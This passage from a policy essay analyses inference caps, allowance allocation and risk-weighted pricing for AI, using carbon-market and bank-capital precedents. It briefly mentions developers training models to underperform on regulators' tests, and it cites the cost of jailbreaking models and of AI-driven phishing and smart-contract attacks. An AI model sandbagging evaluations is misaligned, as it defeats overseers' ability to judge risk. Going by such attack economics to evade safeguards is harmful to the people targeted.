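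Efficiency gains also weaken taxes on computation. If a task needs a third of the FLOP, the tax on that task falls by two thirds, and the tax doesn't limit total use. A fixed charge per token, by contrast, grows relative to the price as tokens become cheaper. A $1 charge is 20% of a $5 price and 100% of a $1 price. Calero observes that a tax also restrains companies less as AI becomes more valuable to them, but considers this partly an advantage because it relieves pressure that would build up under a fixed cap.

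Auctioning allowances can raise as much revenue as a tax. If the government auctioned 10 million allowances and the price settled at $1,000 each, it would collect $10 billion. A tax of $1,000 on the amount of inference covered by one allowance would raise the same sum if it led companies to run the same total amount of inference.

### Europe's surplus

The European carbon market's first cap, for 2005 to 2007, was too high. Governments had set it using estimates, before anyone had audited the emissions. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more allowances than they needed. Within weeks the price fell from about €30 to less than half of that. Companies couldn't carry these allowances over to the next period, so by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless.

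From 2008 companies could bank allowances, which stopped the price from falling to zero but let a surplus build up. The recession cut emissions while the supply of allowances stayed the same, and companies also brought in cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen from close to €30 in mid-2008 to below €5.

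Emissions stayed within the cap and companies met the target cheaply, so a low price does not prove that the policy failed. But the low price gave companies little reason to invest in cleaner plants, and they could have used the banked allowances to exceed later caps.

The European Union first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances that it had planned to auction between 2014 and 2016. In 2019 it opened the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the supply by a fixed rule based on the European Commission's yearly count of unused allowances. At the time, if the count was above 833 million, the Commission withheld 24% of that number from the next twelve months' auctions and put them in the reserve. If the count was below 400 million, the reserve released 100 million. The count at the end of 2018 was 1.65 billion, so the Commission withheld 397 million. At the start of 2023 the Union cancelled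 about 2.5 billion allowances in the reserve.

The price rose from about €8 at the beginning of 2018 to about €25 a year later, before the reserve had withheld many allowances, because traders anticipated the cut in supply. Expensive gas and plans for a tighter cap helped push it past €80 at the end of 2021. The Union also made the cap fall faster, by 2.2% of its original level each year from 2021 and 4.3% from 2024.

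Six years passed between the peak of the surplus and the opening of the reserve. If the computation needed for a task fell by a factor of three each year, a flat inference cap would permit 729 times as much output after six years. Cutting the cap by 4.3% a year would offset very little of that growth. A regulator could copy the rule, but would have to apply it every few months and make much larger adjustments.

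### Price limits, banking and automatic cuts

Limits on the price work faster than a reserve because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a count. California's carbon market has had a minimum auction price since 2012, when it was $10 a tonne. The regulator won't sell for less and keeps any allowances left unsold. To set a ceiling, it promises to sell extra allowances at a stated price to anyone who wants them.

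The two companies in the earlier example, Ash and Birch, would pay about 0.008 for an allowance under a cap of 12 units. With a price floor of 0.015, they would buy only 10.6 units, and the regulator would keep the other 1.4. Under a cap of 8, the price would be about 0.040. With a price ceiling of 0.030, they would buy 8.8 units, so the regulator would have to issue 0.8 more than it had planned. The price limits therefore adjust a cap that turns out too loose or too tight. The scheme works like a tax when the price is at the floor or ceiling, and as a cap when the price is between them.

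Combining a price floor with a price ceiling is a sensible compromise for harms that rise smoothly. If harm jumps at a threshold, selling unlimited allowances at the ceiling price defeats the purpose, because companies could buy their way past the threshold. The regulator could instead sell a fixed number of extra allowances at the ceiling price and let the market price rise once they were gone. A price floor requires the government to auction a good share of the allowances. If it gave them all away, it would have to buy some back to support the price.

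Banking, or saving allowances for later years, is much more dangerous for an inference cap than for a carbon cap. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage if it is emitted next year, but an allowance for 10²¹ FLOP covers three times as much work if efficiency triples. If efficiency triples every year, a regulator might cut the cap from 10 million allowances to 3.3 million and then 1.1 million to hold output level. Companies that banked a million allowances in the first year and used them in the third would nearly double that year's cap. They would have a strong reason to do this, because each allowance would be worth at least nine times as much if demand for the work held steady. Bornstein and Bedi let companies save surplus allowances and state no limit.

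Banning banking would make leftover allowances worthless at the end of each period, as happened in the EU's carbon market in 2007. It would be better to let companies bank allowances but shrink the banked allowances at the same rate as the cap. If the cap fell by two-thirds a year to match efficiency gains, a million allowances saved for a year would become 333,000, enough to cover about as much AI use as the original million. Companies could still save for a busy season, but they couldn't profit from efficiency gains just by waiting.

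The cuts could also follow an automatic rule. The regulator would already have an approved number of FLOP per token for each model, so it could run a fixed set of tasks every quarter and count the computation they used instead of estimating it from prices. If the count fell by 24% in a quarter, equivalent to a threefold fall over a year, the next quarter's cap would also fall by 24%. The regulator would need to change the tasks from time to time, because developers would tune their models to them.

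Calero suggests two other kinds of automatic rule for slowing AI. One is a schedule written in advance that applies unless someone overrides it. The other is a circuit-breaker that trips when a measure passes a set level. For an inference cap, that measure could be unemployment. With either rule, officials don't have to negotiate every change while the technology advances. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A's ceiling on capabilities as rising gradually, which would also need some kind of schedule.

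Companies could plan around a published rule, but lowering the cap as the industry's average efficiency improves might lead large companies to improve more slowly. If a company with 40% of the market reduced its computation per task, the cap would shrink noticeably for everyone, itself included. A small company that halved its computation per task would keep nearly all the benefit, because it would barely affect the average.

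## Who receives the allowances

At $1,000 each, the 10 million allowances in the earlier examples are worth $10 billion a year. The government could give them to companies in proportion to past use or current output, sell them, or divide them equally among the population. In the earlier trading model, a fixed allocation changed who paid whom but not how much inference anyone ran. Bornstein and Bedi's allocation isn't fixed, so their scheme has no cap.

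### Allowances for past use

The simplest method, known as grandfathering, gives each company

A = γ × H

where *H* is its use in some past period and *γ* is a fraction below one, which the regulator lowers over time. If *γ* is 0.8, a company that ran 5 million allowances' worth of inference in the base year gets 4 million.

This works badly in an industry where a company can grow tenfold in a year or two. Suppose an older company ran 5 million allowances' worth of inference in the base year and a newer one ran 500,000, so that the cap is 4.4 million. By the time the scheme starts, the newer company has caught up and each uses 2.2 million. The older company received 4 million allowances and sells 1.8 million of them. The newer one received 400,000 and has to buy 1.8 million. At $1,000 each, it pays its rival $1.8 billion a year because it was smaller in the base year. A later base year would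 be fairer to the newer company, but companies that expected it could run pointless inference to raise *H*.

Free allowances don't keep prices down for customers, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. In the early years of the European carbon market, power companies received nearly all their allowances free. Jos Sijm and colleagues estimated in 2006 that those in Germany and the Netherlands still passed on 60 to 100% of the allowance price in their electricity prices.

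The gain goes to shareholders, who are a narrow group. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients, which run from zero for perfect equality to one if a single person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated.

### Why benchmarking is not a fixed cap

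Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmark allocation, which gives each company

A = O × B × C

In a carbon market, *O* might be tonnes of steel and *B* the carbon dioxide that a good steelworks emits per tonne. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator can raise it for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for a company that broke the rules or abused a monopoly. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi define *O* as the number of FLOP the company runs and *B* as the energy needed per FLOP.

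In the table, one unit of inference is 10²¹ FLOP, one allowance covers a megawatt-hour, and the benchmark is 0.9 megawatt-hours per unit. One company needs 0.8 megawatt-hours per unit and the other 1.0. All the table's figures are in millions.

| | Efficient company | Inefficient company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, first year | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Allowances received | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Allowances needed | 4 | 5 | 9 |
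| Inference after both double | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Allowances received | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Allowances needed | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Both companies have doubled their inference and electricity use, and both still comply once the inefficient one has bought the other's surplus. The scheme limits the average energy per operation to 0.9 but does not limit the number of operations. By Bornstein and Bedi's own definitions, their proposal is a credit programme, in which total emissions can rise because every company that beats the standard earns credits, rather than cap-and-trade, in which companies can never generate new allowances.

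A stricter benchmark doesn't help. At a benchmark of 0.8, the efficient company has no allowances to sell. The inefficient one gets a fifth fewer allowances than it needs however much it runs, because its allowances shrink along with its output. It has to find better chips or shut down, while the efficient company can expand without limit.

The formula also changes the incentive to run inference. The cost of the allowances for one more unit is

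allowance price × (energy the company needs per unit − *B* × *C*)

The net allowance cost of each extra unit is zero for a company exactly at the benchmark. For a more efficient company it is negative, so the scheme pays it to run more. Ash, from the earlier example, ran 10 units without the scheme. Suppose it needs 0.8 allowances per unit, the benchmark is 0.9 and an allowance costs 0.019. Ash's running cost then falls from 0.01 to about 0.008, and it runs 11.1 units. Bornstein and Bedi's proof that companies compute less assumes a fixed allocation, but the allocation isn't fixed under their formula. They mention the European practice of using a two-year average of output, which would delay the reward for growing but not remove it.

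The formula also fails to reward efficient models. If the efficient company learns to give the same answers with half the computation, its inference falls from 5 million units to 2.5 million and its surplus falls from 500,000 allowances to 250,000. DeepSeek, which Bornstein and Bedi cite as an example to follow, is famous for this kind of saving. An AI company could get more allowances by using more computation for the same answer, whereas a steelworks can't get more by burning more coal for the same steel. The output in the formula should be something customers want, such as completed tasks. Tasks are hard to define, though, and counting tokens would be better than counting computation only if the regulator could stop companies from padding their answers.

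To turn the formula into a cap, the regulator has to fix the total and scale every company's claim to fit:

company's allowances = cap × (its *O* × *B* × *C*) / (the sum of *O* × *B* × *C* for all companies)

The European Union does something like this. When industry's claims to free allowances exceeded the amount available, the EU multiplied them by a correction factor, which reduced them by about 6% in 2013 and by more in later years.

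With a cap of 9 million, the two companies in the table would still get 4.5 million allowances each if both doubled their inference, and they would have to cut back. But either could gain at the other's expense. If only the efficient company doubled its inference, it would get 6 million and its rival 3 million. To stop companies from computing more just to win a larger share, the regulator would also have to take *O* from a past year. The result would be much like grandfathering, except that a company with wasteful chips would no longer get extra allowances for them.

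### China's carbon market

China's national carbon market works much as Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would. It opened for trading in July 2021 and covered about 2,200 power companies, which emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The government gave each company free allowances equal to the electricity it generated multiplied by a benchmark. For the first two years of emissions, the benchmark for large conventional coal plants was 0.877 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so a plant that generated a million megawatt-hours got 877,000 allowances.

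China's government cut that benchmark by about 6% for 2021, but the country's thermal power generation grew by more than 8% that year, which offset the cut. Smaller coal plants also had a more generous benchmark than large ones, and gas plants had a much stricter one, so the scheme did little to move generation from coal to gas. An inference regulator would face similar pressure to set a more generous benchmark for owners of old chips.

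Economists call this design a tradable performance standard. Lawrence Goulder and colleagues modelled the Chinese version and found that it cost more than a fixed cap for the same cut in emissions. The free allowances act as a subsidy for generating electricity, so companies forgo cheap reductions they could make by generating less.

A fast-growing country has good reasons to start this way. It doesn't have to guess how much electricity it will need, and a mistaken forecast can't shut down its factories. Demand for inference is even harder to predict than demand for electricity. If the government only wants less electricity used per operation, a performance standard may be the better choice. But such a standard can't guarantee that total emissions or the number of AI agents will stay down.

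China is moving towards fixed caps on emissions. In March 2025 it extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. In August 2025 its leadership announced absolute caps from 2027 for industries whose emissions are relatively stable. It also plans to have a national market based on a fixed cap by 2030, in which the government sells some allowances. The caps will therefore come first in industries where growth has slowed. AI is growing fast, so a government that followed the same sequence might not cap inference for a long time.

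### Would small companies have anything to sell?

Bornstein and Bedi plan for startups to sell surplus allowances, but the scheme covers only companies above a FLOP threshold. The smallest companies and most academics would therefore neither owe allowances nor receive any to sell.

Among the companies covered, the large ones probably use less energy per operation. Google designs its own chips, and its data centres use about 9% more electricity than the computers inside them. The industry average is about 56%, according to the Uptime Institute's surveys. With identical chips, a company using an average data centre would therefore need 1.43 times as much electricity per operation as Google. A large provider can also process many customers' requests together, while a small one may keep a chip switched on for only a few. Bornstein and Bedi's own example of rapid progress is Google, which cut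 its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

A startup can avoid much of this disadvantage by renting from a large cloud company, but that makes it only about as efficient as its competitors. Startups sometimes find better ways to build models, but as shown above, the formula gives them no allowances for computing less.

Even an efficient startup wouldn't earn much from selling allowances. Suppose it runs 100,000 units, or 1% of the total in the first year of the table, and beats the benchmark by 0.1 megawatt-hours on each. It would have 10,000 spare allowances, worth $10 million at $1,000 each. Renting H100s to run that much inference would cost about $370 million at the rents used earlier, so the sale would cover less than 3% of it. Raising the startup's assistance factor would help it more, but large companies might then split off small subsidiaries to qualify, and every company would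 lobby for a higher factor.

### Large buyers and sellers

The startup might not get $1,000 for its allowances, because the buyers could be a handful of large companies. Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) analyses this problem, assuming one company big enough to move the price and many others that take the price as given. If the large company needs to buy allowances, it buys too few, because each extra purchase raises the price of all the others. If it has allowances to sell, it sells too few, to keep the price up. It has no reason to distort the market only if it is allocated exactly as many allowances as it would use at the competitive price. Any other allocation raises the industry's total cost of meeting the cap.

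In an example of this, Ash is now a single large company, and Birch still stands for many small ones. The cap is 10 units, and Birch gets whatever Ash doesn't.

| Ash's allocation | Price | Ash's use | Birch's use | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 5.54 | 4.46 | 0.639 |
| 5.88 | 0.019 | 5.88 | 4.12 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 7.15 | 2.85 | 0.676 |

In the first row, Ash buys 0.54 allowances instead of the 0.88 it would buy in a competitive market. The price nearly halves, and the small companies' income from selling allowances falls by two-thirds. In the last row, Ash could sell 2.12 allowances at the competitive price, but it sells only 0.85 and gets more than four times as much for each. The damage is much worse when the large company starts with too many allowances, which is what grandfathering tends to produce in a growing industry. (The sizes depend on the assumed demand.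 Small companies in this example will pay a great deal for their last few units.)

Several large AI companies would compete for allowances, so none would have as much power as Ash. But they also compete for customers, which Hahn's analysis leaves out. Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder pointed out in 1989 that a company might buy up pollution rights to raise its rivals' costs. An AI company might overpay for allowances this year if that kept a promising startup from winning its customers next year.

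Carbon markets have rules against hoarding. California limits the number of allowances that one company or group of companies may hold. The limit is 10% of the first 25 million allowances in the year's budget plus 2.5% of the rest. With a budget of 300 million, that is about 9.4 million allowances, or 3%. California exempts allowances that a company needs to cover its own emissions, so the limit applies mainly to spare allowances. Without such an exemption, a company that served 40% of AI customers could not stay under a similar limit on inference allowances. California also stops most regulated companies from buying more than 25% of the allowances in any one auction.

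Some allowances can be reserved for newcomers. The European Union set aside 5% of its allowances for 2013 to 2020 for new plants and expansions. The American sulphur dioxide scheme, which began in the 1990s, withheld about 2.8% of allowances each year and auctioned them, partly to ensure that new power companies could buy some. In the inference scheme, a 5% reserve would hold 500,000 allowances. That could supply several startups at first, but a successful one might outgrow the whole reserve within a year and then have to buy from its competitors.

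### Auctions and Plan A's dividend

If the government auctions all the allowances, newcomers and established companies pay the same price, and the public gets the $10 billion. Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions because they expect companies to relocate, a risk that depends on how the law treats foreign providers. Their description of free allocation as the practice of the leading carbon markets is only partly true. The European Union planned to auction about 57% of its allowances between 2013 and 2020, and most of its power stations have had to buy theirs since 2013.

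Auctions don't eliminate market power, so an auction with a few big bidders needs a price floor. If the government auctioned ten allowances and Ash bid as a competitive company would, Ash would buy 5.88 of them at 0.019 each. But Ash would do better to bid for only five. The small companies together want no more than five even when allowances are free, so the price would drop to zero and the government would raise nothing. With a price floor of 0.015, Ash would buy 5.74 and the government would raise about four-fifths of what a competitive auction would.

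Plan A is the most ambitious proposal for selling permits, though its permits are for hardware instead of inference. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A gives something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Participating countries would limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. In 2032, the American caps would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot would cost around $200,000.

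Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but the scenario's figure is fourfold growth a year. Over three years, the stock would grow 64-fold at the scenario's rate and 8-fold if it doubled each year. A doubling is closer to the scenario's projection for the whole economy, which grows by about 85% a year at that point.

According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction the permits and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario, in which most of the permit fees go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Two people who helped write the plan discuss the last two figures in the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026),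 whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, instead starts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and has it reach $1.6 million in 2035. This dividend is pegged to compute because most other goods become much cheaper, and the dollar amounts are adjusted for that deflation.

The 2032 dividend is at least consistent with the permit price. If the number of robots in the United States grew from 20 million to 80 million in a year, companies would need 60 million new permits. At $200,000 each, these would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults, before counting any permits for chips. The United States would also send an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults in the rest of the world, excluding China, according to Benzinga. That adds $4.8 trillion. The two payments total more than half of US economic output in 2025, so they are possible only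 if the economy grows as fast as the scenario assumes.

In that scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people would depend on the dividend. Voters would therefore have a stake in how many permits the government sells. If selling 10% more permits lowered the price by only 5%, everyone's dividend would rise, and a government that wanted to keep the cap tight for safety reasons would have to resist pressure from voters. If the price fell by 20% instead, the dividend would shrink and voters would prefer a tighter cap.

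Countries would also have to agree on their shares of the world total, which again raises the question of whether to base allowances on past use. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, while China has more industrial robots than any other country. Each would want shares based on existing numbers for the machine it leads in and a different formula for the other.

### A share for every person

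In May 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might one day receive "universal basic compute" in place of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future model, which Altman called GPT-7. They could use their share, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

A government could divide inference allowances in the same way. If it shared 10 million allowances equally among 270 million American adults, each would get 0.037 of an allowance a year, enough for about 135 exchanges a day with the 500-billion-parameter model from the first section. At $1,000 an allowance, each adult's share would sell for $37. This is tiny compared with Plan A's dividend because the example assumes a loose cap and a low price.

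Altman's share would include the computing itself, whereas someone who wanted to use an allowance would have to give it to an AI company and still pay for the chips and electricity. Most people would presumably sell their allowances.

If everyone sells their personal allowances, the result is nearly the same as an auction whose proceeds the government divides equally, but the auction is much simpler to run. In 2008 the British government estimated that personal carbon allowances would cost £700 million to £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run. An inference scheme could be cheaper, because people wouldn't have to surrender allowances at every petrol pump, but the cost could still use up a good part of $37 a head. Personal allowances do add a choice, because a person who thought there was too much AI could refuse to sell, which would slightly reduce total inference.

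Some people would like individuals to own a share because a government can stop paying a dividend. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour the market doesn't value highly, such as the elderly, and that this could continue indefinitely, but it acknowledges that people would understandably want a stronger guarantee. Allowances wouldn't provide that guarantee, since the government issues new ones every year and could change who receives them. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to ownership, a national wealth fund that would be paid for partly by AI companies and would pay dividends to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

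Letting people resell their allowances also carries a risk if they can sell many years' worth at once. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A government could let people sell only the current year's allowances, so anyone who sold too cheaply would have another chance the next year.

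## Charging riskier uses more

Units of computation, unlike tonnes of carbon, don't all cause the same amount of harm. Whoever receives the allowances first, trading moves them to the buyers who will pay the most, and some of those buyers may be doing the most harm. This is the main reason Calero doubts that cap-and-trade suits AI.

Under a plain cap, a user carries on as long as

value of the use > units of inference × (running cost + allowance price)

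Harm doesn't appear in this condition. The market therefore removes the uses that are worth least to their buyers per unit of computation, whether or not they hurt anyone. Suppose a fraudster spends $80 on inference and expects to take $10,000, while a tutoring service spends $80 and earns $100. If allowances make inference 50% more expensive, each has to pay $120. The fraudster still expects to clear $9,880, and the tutoring service closes. (At the chip rents used earlier, an allowance would have to cost about $1,850 to raise the price that much.)

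### What misuse costs and what it earns

Published figures for crime often show a wider gap between earnings and costs than this example. In a study by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, reported by IT-Online, AI agents carried out sophisticated attacks for less than $50 in model use. Attacks at that level used to require a human team costing about $100,000. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. The hackers in these cases may not have used AI, but according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), a lone hacker recently used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim.

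At $50 an attempt, the smallest of those three ransoms would pay for 88,000 attempts. If inference cost 50% more, the same ransom would still pay for about 59,000.

Fraud can also be very profitable. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gave a US Senate committee figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scams that had visibly paid vendors of AI tools took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Their median daily takings were $4,838, compared with $518. Large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, so AI didn't necessarily cause the whole gap. Still, the daily difference would cover the rent on enough chips to produce more than a billion tokens from the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, so an operation with such takings could easily pay a higher price.

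BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* describes a field experiment in which researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 people. Having AI research each target and write a personal email cost about $0.03 a message. People clicked on about 10% of these emails, compared with about 4% of generic ones. An attacker would therefore pay $3 per 100 emails for six extra clicks, or 50 cents each. If the price rose by half, an extra click would cost 75 cents, and an attacker would go back to generic emails only if a click was worth less than that.

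### Where a higher price would bite

Some misuse has much thinner profit margins. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents search for flaws in 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and measured in simulation how much a thief could take. In October 2025, running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476 and turned up two flaws worth $3,694 in total. A price rise of just over 6% would have wiped out the profit, and a rise of 50% would have left the thief with a loss of about $1,500. With the same 50% rise, a developer checking a single contract would have paid $1.83 instead of $1.22. In this case, a higher price hurts the thief far more than the developer because the thief has to search thousands of contracts.

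The protection wouldn't last. Xiao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for a successful attack were falling by about 22% every two months. At that rate, this drop would offset a 50% price rise in a little over three months. Thieves can also skip the less profitable targets. In a separate test on contracts that real thieves had already robbed, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money the agents could take.

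A higher price would mainly benefit people and organisations that are barely worth attacking. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) observes that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully when an agent can probe a system for a few dollars. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that this will expose organisations with outdated security, including some that had assumed attackers wouldn't bother with them. If an attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding $60,000, it earns $60 on average, so it is worth making if it costs $50 but not if it costs $75.

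Spam is the oldest test of this idea. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to complete a laborious calculation for each email. This would cost an ordinary person almost nothing but be expensive for someone sending millions. Laurie and Clayton (2004) found that a calculation laborious enough to make spam unprofitable would also stop many legitimate senders, and that spammers could steal processing time from other people's computers. A uniform price on inference has the same two weaknesses.

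### How risk weights work

A regulator could try to fix this by requiring more allowances for riskier computation. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes this for training runs. The regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs. Independent evaluations of each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse would then inform a multiplier, or *risk weight*:

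permits owed = compute used × risk weight

Christoph gives no values for the weights. If a careful developer had a weight of 0.8 and a careless one 1.5, the first would need 80 permits for a run of 100 units and the second would need 150. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rule, so the regulator wouldn't have to watch every run.

Christoph doesn't propose weights for inference, but extending the idea to it is simple. A company would multiply the inference in each category by that category's weight and add up the results. The table shows an industry with a cap of 100 allowances and invented weights of 0.5, 1 and 3.

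| Category | Weight | Inference, first year | Allowances owed | Inference, second year | Allowances owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 76 | 38 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| High risk | 3 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

The companies meet the cap in both years but run 30% more inference in the second. The total could be as low as 33 units if all inference were high-risk, or as high as 200 if it were all low-risk. A weighted cap limits estimated risk and lets total computation vary. This is a problem if the government also wants to limit electricity use or job losses, since a bookkeeping agent may be very unlikely to hurt anyone but still replace a bookkeeper. A government with both aims would need two caps, one weighted by risk and one on total computation.

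Ideally, the weight would equal the harm done by a unit of inference divided by the price of an allowance. If an allowance costs $1,000 and some kind of use does $3,000 of harm per unit, a weight of 3 makes the user pay for the harm. But that charge may not deter the user. An allowance at $1,000 adds about 27% to the chip rent, so a weight of 3 adds 81% and raises the cost of a $50 attack to about $90. Raising it to the $100,000 cost of a human team would take a weight of about 7,400, and at that point the regulator might as well ban the use.

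Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor could also give safer companies more allowances. But an allocation fixed in advance only makes a company richer or poorer, whereas a risk weight makes each risky use more expensive.

### Trading ratios for sulphur dioxide

Environmental economists have studied the same problem in the American market for sulphur dioxide allowances. Power stations traded these allowances ton for ton, although a ton does more damage near a big city. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) calculated how much more. They put a year's emissions into a computer model, added one ton of one pollutant at one source, and recalculated the national damage, most of it from early deaths. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources.

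In an article for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn explain that one ton of sulphur dioxide emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, did as much damage as 50 tons in Klamath County, Oregon. If a Hudson plant buys one allowance from a Klamath plant and uses it, total emissions stay the same, but that ton does 50 times the damage it would have done in Klamath. Muller and Mendelsohn would require the Hudson plant to buy 50 allowances instead. They estimated that such trading ratios would save $310 million to $940 million a year. Setting total emissions at the right level and covering more sources would save many times as much.

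In a comment under the same title, Fraas and Lutter (2012) objected that damage estimates for individual sources were not ready for use in regulation. That objection is much stronger for AI. A power station's location is known, and researchers have studied for decades how its smoke affects death rates. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from a billion tokens of programming help. The harm per unit also varies far more than fiftyfold, because most requests hurt nobody and a few could help kill thousands of people. Good weights would therefore matter more for AI than for sulphur dioxide, but a regulator is less likely to get them right.

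The American government later tried something like a weight when it ruled in 2005 that, from 2010, power stations in much of the eastern United States would have to surrender two newly issued allowances for each ton they emitted. A federal court rejected the rule in 2008, partly because the law didn't let the government devalue allowances in this way. The replacement rule set separate limits for each state, and the national allowances became almost worthless. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute the market's collapse to the court decisions and the rules that followed. When legislators create inference allowances, they should explicitly let the regulator change the weights, even though this would make companies more reluctant to bank allowances.

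### Risk weights in banking

Christoph cites bank capital rules, which have used risk weights since 1988, as a precedent. Under that year's Basel agreement, a bank needed $8 of capital, mostly its shareholders' money, for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. A business loan had a weight of 100%, a home mortgage 50% and a bond from a rich country's government zero, so $100 of mortgages required $4 of capital.

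Banks responded by looking for assets that were riskier than their weights implied. In the United States, securities with the highest credit ratings had a weight of 20% from 2002. A bank that swapped $100 of mortgages for top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages needed only $1.60 of capital against them. In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, many of those securities turned out to be much riskier than their ratings implied.

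A 2004 revision let large banks estimate risks with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, reported that differences in how banks calculated their weights could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. Regulators have since added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which ignores the weights, and a rule that a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

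Both backstops would be useful for inference. A plain cap alongside the weighted one would work like the first. For the second, the regulator could require a company owing 100 allowances under the standard weights to surrender at least 72.5, however well it does in its evaluations.

Christoph concludes from carbon markets and banking that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. That is reasonable if the pricing errors are random, but companies look for errors that favour them, so a weight that is too low attracts more of the activity whose risk the regulator has underestimated.

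### Four ways to set the weights

The regulator could base the weights on the capability of the model, the company's safeguards, the identity of the customer or the use itself.

Weights based on capability would require the least information about users, because the regulator would already collect each company's total for each model. Calero's tax on deployment also rises with a model's capability. If job losses depended on the amount of AI use and not on capability, Calero would tax all use at a flat rate, and if AI wasn't displacing workers, there would be no tax. The two big problems Calero sees are that it is hard to tell which systems are the most capable and that companies could switch to open-weight models if the tax got too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a very imperfect one.

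A developer could also train its model to do badly on the regulator's tests, or get more out of a model with a low weight by running it for longer. Better models may also need less computation for the same job. Across four generations of Anthropic's models, Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. If the newest model had a weight of 3 and the oldest a weight of 1, an attacker would still need 10% fewer allowances with the newest (0.3 × 3 = 0.9), assuming the same computation per token.

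Christoph's permits reward safeguards. A company that runs 3 million units of inference and gets its weight reduced from 1 to 0.5 saves 1.5 million allowances, worth $1.5 billion a year at $1,000 each. That would fund a lot of safety work, but companies could also spend heavily on pressuring the evaluators. Issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, which created a conflict of interest. To avoid this, it would be better for the regulator to assign evaluators and charge all companies for the cost. A halved weight also lets a company run twice as much inference with the same allowances. If it does, the total harm falls only if the safeguards cut the harm per unit by more than half. Because monitoring users is itself a safeguard, the discount would also encourage companies to read more of their customers' conversations.

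If weights depended on the customer, hospitals and universities might get a weight of 0.5 and anonymous users a weight of 3. Companies would have to check identities, as banks do, but criminals would use stolen accounts or front companies. Every industry would ask for the hospitals' weight. Moving a million units from a weight of 3 to a weight of 1 would save an industry 2 million allowances, or $2 billion a year, so it could afford to keep lobbying.

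Weights based on use track harm most closely but require the most surveillance. The essay *Risk Tokens*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests a version without allowances. The company serving the model would run software to classify each request and answer, and charge more for risky ones. A question about how proteins fold would cost the normal price, while questions about making toxins would cost more and more as the user kept asking. According to the essay, getting past a model's safeguards often takes 50 to 500 attempts and costs less than $10, but could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars with rising prices.

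The essay also suggests a more ambitious method, which is to examine the model's internal activity for signs of dangerous reasoning, but at the time of writing this took a person hours even for short prompts. If allowances depended on use, auditors would also need to see samples of users' requests, because a company could otherwise save money by labelling everything low-risk. Users could also break a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. The essay acknowledges that high prices could restrict some research to rich institutions and suggests grants for the others.

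### Charging for a use or refusing it

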